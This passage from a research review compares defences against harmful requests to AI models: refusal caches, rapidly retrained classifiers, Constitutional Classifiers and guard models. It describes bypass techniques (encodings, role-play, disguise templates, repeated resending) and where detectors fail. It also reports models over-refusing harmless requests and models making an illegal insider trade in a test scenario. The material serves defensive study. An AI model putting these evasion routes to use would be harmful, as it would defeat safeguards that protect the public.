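When a cache answers a harmful request with the stored answer to a similar harmless one, the harm depends on how useful that answer is for the harmful purpose. Instructions for killing a Python process don't help anyone kill a person, and many of the pairs in XSTest are like this. Advice on opening a lock, however, is as useful to a burglar as to someone locked out of their home. Even then, the burglar could probably have got the advice from the model by claiming to be locked out, so the cache mainly saves him from having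 to lie.

The operator can prevent the error by putting an input classifier in front of the cache or by caching only refusals. A cache of refusals can refuse harmless requests, but it can never give out a harmful answer. It would save little computation because almost all requests would still go to the model.

A persistent user could exploit the checks that keep a semantic cache accurate by resending the same text. Surplus sends the model a fifth of the requests it could answer from its cache, and vCache also sends some at random. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per try, storing the first refusal cut the chance of success in 100 tries from 63% to 1%. If a fifth of the repeats reached the model, the chance would rise to about 19%. An operator could avoid this by returning the stored refusal to the user and running the check in the background.

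### What a test of cached refusals would need

Cui, Schroeder, Gill, Baral and their colleagues all measured the reuse of ordinary answers, and none reports results for refusals. As a simple first test, a researcher could store refusals for the 200 harmful requests in XSTest, send its 250 harmless ones and count the matches at each threshold. This would show how the store handles difficult cases, but not how often such cases occur.

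Estimating the rate of false refusals in real use takes far more data. If none of 250 harmless requests matched, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would mean nearly 12,000 false refusals in the example above. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value requires around 100,000 harmless requests from ordinary traffic.

The harmful requests should also come from real users, and the stored requests should come from an earlier period and from different people than the test requests. The log should include what users sent after a refusal, because they may reword a request until its similarity score falls below the threshold. People would have to decide which requests are harmful, since a test that treats the model's own replies as correct can't detect the model's false refusals. Each harmful request would also need a severity rating.

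Researchers would then have to run the same requests through the model with the store switched off, to count only the harmful answers the store prevents and the false refusals it adds. They should also include an input classifier trained on the same stored requests. A refusal store with a loose threshold already works much like a classifier, because it blocks any request close enough to a known example.

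## Tests of generalising from known examples to unseen requests

An operator can use a known harmful request as a training example instead of storing it as an entry to look up. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared five ways to use the same few examples, from written patterns to a retrained classifier. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, simulates the situation of an AI company that has just seen a new type of bypass prompt and wants to block every prompt of that type, whatever its wording.

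### Five defences built from the same examples

The benchmark has six types of attack, which include encoding a request, hiding it in a writing or programming task, and leading up to it over several messages. The researchers ran each type on three sets of 100 harmful tasks. They used the first set to produce attacks for the defences to learn from, the second to test them on the same types of attack, and the third to test them on altered versions of those types, such as a different encoding. The sets had no tasks in common, so an exact-match blocklist of the attacks from the first set would probably have matched nothing in the other two.

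The defences received between one and 25 successful attacks of each type. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per type, each imitating one of those attacks but containing a different harmful request. All five defences used the original attacks, the variants and harmless requests from WildChat.

| Defence | How it uses the examples |
|---|---|
| Written patterns | A model writes a regex for each attack and variant, and any match blocks a request |
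| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless requests |
| Classifier with examples | The classifier Llama Guard 2 gets the five most similar known attacks along with each new request |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training on the examples changes Llama Guard 2's weights |
| Defensive text | The system adds a reminder to each request, chosen because it stopped a similar attack |

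For each attack, the model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched the attack but none of a fixed set of harmless requests. The 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants could produce thousands of patterns, which would fit on an Azure OpenAI blocklist but far exceed Amazon's limit of 30 regexes.

Peng and colleagues tested the defences on GPT-4o and two small open models. After one observed attack of each type, fine-tuning the classifier cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same types and 93.6% for altered ones.

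Written patterns cut the success rate of the same types of attack more than fifteenfold, so fewer than 67 would get through for every 1,000 that succeeded without them. On altered attacks, the patterns lost much more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did. So did the embedding classifier, which uses the same kind of embeddings as a semantic cache. All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level. They had also trained it on other WildChat requests, so it might refuse more harmless requests on a service with different users.

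The machine-written variants helped the fine-tuned classifier most. Averaged over the same and altered types, 12% of attacks succeeded against it without the variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per type. The variants only halved the attack success rate for the patterns and the embedding classifier. A classifier in training can learn what a thousand variants have in common, instead of storing each one as a separate entry as a list does.

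This is the most direct comparison between a list and defences that generalise, because all of them were built from the same attacks and tested in the same way. Most other studies compare finished products with different training data.

The benchmark omits several things an operator would need to know. It has no exact blocklist or cached refusals, so the written patterns are the closest thing to a list. It gives each type of attack equal weight, whereas in real traffic people may copy a few texts thousands of times, as they did in WildChat. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so the attacks don't adapt to the new defences. Because every test request is disguised, the results don't show whether a classifier that has learned about burglary would recognise a plain request about poison.

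Peng and colleagues also assume that the company notices successful attacks afterwards. They concede that a quick response may not be enough when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

### Retraining a classifier within a day

A commercial version of this method has been running since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its classifier. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless, and the system retrains the classifier. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor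 training texts.

The study scores the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful requests that it blocks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Sangfor handled the six threats in the order shown, and trained each new version of the classifier on the new threat and all the earlier threats.

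| New threat | Original classifier | Just before training on the threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

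A few dozen examples were enough for the classifier to recognise new requests of the same kind, but training on one threat did little to help it recognise the next. Five rounds of training on other threats raised its score for mathematical symbols by 11 points, and the round on mathematical symbols raised it by another 28.

Some of the gain carried over to attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic. On a version of the mathematical attack from a published paper, the score rose from 77 to 92 in the same round. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The team also chose threats that its classifier had missed, so the low starting scores exaggerate how badly the classifier would do on a typical new request.

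The harmless training texts matter as much as the harmful ones. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, as if role-play itself were harmful. After training on both kinds, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones. For gambling, all the harmless texts were also about gambling, such as advice on how to stop, so the classifier couldn't tell them from the harmful texts by topic alone.

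Sangfor also uses embeddings to look for threats that nobody has reported. The system gives each request a novelty score:

novelty = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

The system groups the most novel requests by similarity and alerts staff when a group has at least 30 members. Unlike a semantic cache, which blocks requests close to known ones, it looks for requests far from known ones to find what the classifier has yet to learn. But a dangerous request that only two people ever send will not form a group of 30, so staff would have to hear of it from a customer or find it themselves.

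A good novelty detector that looks for unusual text can still miss a new subject. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that retrains when requests look unlike its training data. In tests by Ming and colleagues, the classifier scored only 19 on misinformation about territory, because those requests read like ordinary text and never triggered retraining.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

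*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trains classifiers without waiting for anyone to send a harmful request. The method starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and other steps translate, reword and disguise them. One classifier learns from these examples to judge requests, and another learns to check the answer as the AI system writes it.

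A rare request is no harder for the classifier to cover than a common one, provided that a rule covers its subject, because coverage depends on the rules and the invented examples, not on how often real users ask.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial service.

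An improved version refused far less, raising the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 attacks built from techniques they had left out of the training data. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and under 5% of the time with them. Larger input classifiers showed a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that generalising is difficult partly because small models are used to save money.

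*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs much less compute. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The classifier judges the answer together with the request, and the final result gives its score a weight of 45% and the probe's score 55%. In a trial on Claude's traffic in December 2025, this version flagged 0.05% of requests.

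| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | Traffic refused | Serious holes found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points in the earlier study, but they measured the previous design's rate at 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. The evidence on security is thin. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools found methods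 that worked generally against the version with two classifiers in sequence.

The reduction in computation is much clearer. In an example from the study, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer a blocklist to a system like this one.

These figures all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator wanting similar protection against fraud, burglary and forged doctor's notes would need more rules, and each new subject would add false refusals. In the earlier example, a similarity store wrongly refused 995 of a million requests. Anthropic's system would refuse about 500 in a million, most of them probably harmless, while covering a much narrower range of misuse.

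### Guard models on public and new prompts

Operators who can't train their own classifiers can download a guard model, a general-purpose classifier for harmful requests and answers. Published results for guard models are often excellent. *WILDGUARD* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its guard cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 79.8% to 2.4%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that a system that keeps extending its own knowledge base detected 93.1% of attacks, across more than ten types, from the request alone.

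Public test prompts can make a guard look more accurate than it is if its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have learned the public tests.

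The two sets are not directly comparable, though, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that allowed everything would be right on 38% of the public set and 7% of the new set. To correct for this, the last two columns of the next table give estimates of how many harmful prompts each guard blocked. The estimates are calculated from Young's percentages and assume that every guard correctly allowed the ten harmless new prompts.

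| Guard model | Correct on harmless prompts | Correct on public set | Correct on new set | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 91% | 34% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 42% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88% | 85% | 47% | 83% | 43% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66% | 56% | 50% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97% | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19% |

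Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite guard still lose about half or more of their detection rate. Nearly all of Llama Guard 3's apparent 26-point fall disappears, because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. The estimates are rough because Young's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.

Even the corrected fall doesn't prove that the guards had memorised the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to sound like business or research requests, so they differ from the public ones in style as well as being unseen. Some may also be harmless. One asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a guard is arguably right to allow it.

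Disguising a harmful request can be enough to make a guard less likely to block it. *AdaptiveGuard* tested the guard LlamaGuard-8B on 100 plain harmful requests, and the guard blocked 72% of them. It blocked a substantially smaller share of 300 disguised versions of the same requests.

Ming and colleagues found similarly uneven results in 2026. Qwen3Guard-8B had F1 scores between 68 and 96 on six public tests, but 55 on misinformation that could cause injury and 21 on misinformation about territory. The score of 21 may reflect a missing rule more than a failure to generalise. Governments disagree about borders, and examples of fraud and violence don't indicate which territorial claims a particular customer wants blocked.

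In 11% to 14% of their responses, two of Young's ten guards also failed in a way that a blocklist can't, by answering the request instead of judging it. Some of these answers contained the material the guards were supposed to stop.

### Recognising the disguise instead of the harm

A classifier can also generalise from the wrong feature. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* summarises a test called BELLS, which researchers ran in January and February 2025. They wrote 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and turned them into more than 5,000 disguised versions. The harmful prompts covered eleven subjects, from fraud to weapons.

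Several commercial and open-source detectors recognised well-known disguises but not plain harmful questions. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain questions in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. Some detectors also flagged any request inside a familiar bypass template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate disguises but detected none of the requests written in simple encodings.

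Such a detector works much like a pattern list. It covers new requests if they come in a known wrapping, but a user can get past it by removing the wrapping. This may not matter much if the assistant behind it reliably refuses plain harmful requests, because the two safeguards cover different cases. But an operator who relied on the detector alone would let through the simplest harmful requests.

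The comparison is somewhat unfair to products designed to spot attacks rather than harmful subjects. The researchers reply that a service has to deal with both. They tested only a few products, and newer versions may do better.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast for one detector, protectai-v2. Its F1 score was 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts published after the detector's release. The paper attributes this to memorisation. BELLS suggests another explanation. JBB-Behaviors consists largely of plain, direct requests, and a detector that has learned to recognise only disguised requests would miss them regardless of when they were published. The guards in Young's study had error rates of 9% to 28% on prompts from the same collection, so the prompts are not especially hard.

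General-purpose language models did better in BELLS than the specialised detectors when the researchers simply asked them to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. This fits Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers generalise better. A vote among three models raised detection to 94%, from 90% for the best single model, though on only 100 prompts. However, running every request through a second large model could roughly double the computation.

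A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. On about 30% of the prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a request that it classified as harmful or refused one that it classified as harmless. For Mistral Large and Grok-2, the share was above 50%. These models had learned more about which requests are harmful than their refusals showed, and a separate check could use that knowledge without any stored examples.

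### A published prompt and its paraphrases

A model that had only memorised its refusals would decline a well-known harmful prompt but answer a paraphrase of it. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, an undated blog post, reports something closer to the opposite. Its test used a prompt published in November 2023, in which an assistant can trade shares on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 paraphrases of four lengths and ran each text 100 times on each of several models.

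Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, and Qwen 3 in about 31%. Both almost always refused much shorter paraphrases. The post suggests that the prompt had entered the models' training data and created a blind spot. The original study describes GPT-4 often making the trade, so a model trained on that material might learn to do the same.

The failures extend beyond the published wording, however. Qwen 3 failed about as often on paraphrases of similar length, and Llama 3.3 also failed often on those and on longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Some older models did worst on prompts close to the published one, even though their training data may predate it. The post concedes that the prompt's length and structure might be enough to cause the failures.

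An exact blocklist entry for the published prompt would not have fixed the model's failures on similar paraphrases. A blocklist would be the ideal repair if a model failed on just one famous text, because a single entry would fix the problem. The result comes from one scenario in one blog post, and nobody seems to have repeated it. It is better evidence that refusals can vary with length and wording than that training on a prompt causes the variation.

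### When learning requires memorising

Feldman (2020) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model trained on heavy-tailed data may have to memorise rare examples to come close to the lowest possible error. Memorising an example here means getting it right only because it was in the training data.

In simplified form, the theorem states that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ1 × m1 + τ2 × m2 + …

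Here m1 is the expected number of examples that occur once in the training data and that the trained model still gets wrong, m2 is the same for examples that occur twice, and so on. The factor τ1 is the expected share of future cases that will be the same as a given example seen once. It corresponds to Good's corrected count divided by the size of the log.

Suppose a chess player has to learn the right reply to each opening, and the reply to one gives no clue to the reply to another. In Good's sample of 385 games, 126 openings appeared only once, each with a corrected count of 0.39. A player who studied only the more frequent openings and got these 126 wrong would therefore make mistakes in an extra 126 × 0.39/385, or about 13%, of future games.

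The player can't tell in advance which of these openings will come up again. In heavy-tailed data, such examples make up a large enough share that ignoring them lowers accuracy even when the training set is big.

For refusals, the theorem matters most when nothing else in the training data shows how to treat a request. Sangfor's classifier had little basis for judging claims about territory, and its score hardly moved until it trained on some such claims. The same can apply to harmless exceptions. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing "kill" may need an example to learn that killing a Python process is fine.

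The right response to most harmful requests is easier to predict from other requests. A model that has learned not to help anyone open a neighbour's front door can also refuse to help with the back door. It gets the rare request right without having memorised it, so the request adds nothing to the error in Feldman's formula.

The theorem also gives little support to exact blocklists. Feldman extends the argument from single examples to small groups of similar ones, where a memorised example helps with later members of its group, whereas a blocklist entry helps only if the same text returns. The theorem does not show that today's assistants memorise their refusals either, because it concerns the lowest error any learning method can reach.

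Like the earlier coverage formulas, the theorem assumes that the distribution of requests doesn't change, and it counts every error equally. If errors are weighted by the harm they cause, a single request about a weapon that could kill thousands may be worth memorising even though the same request will probably never be made again.
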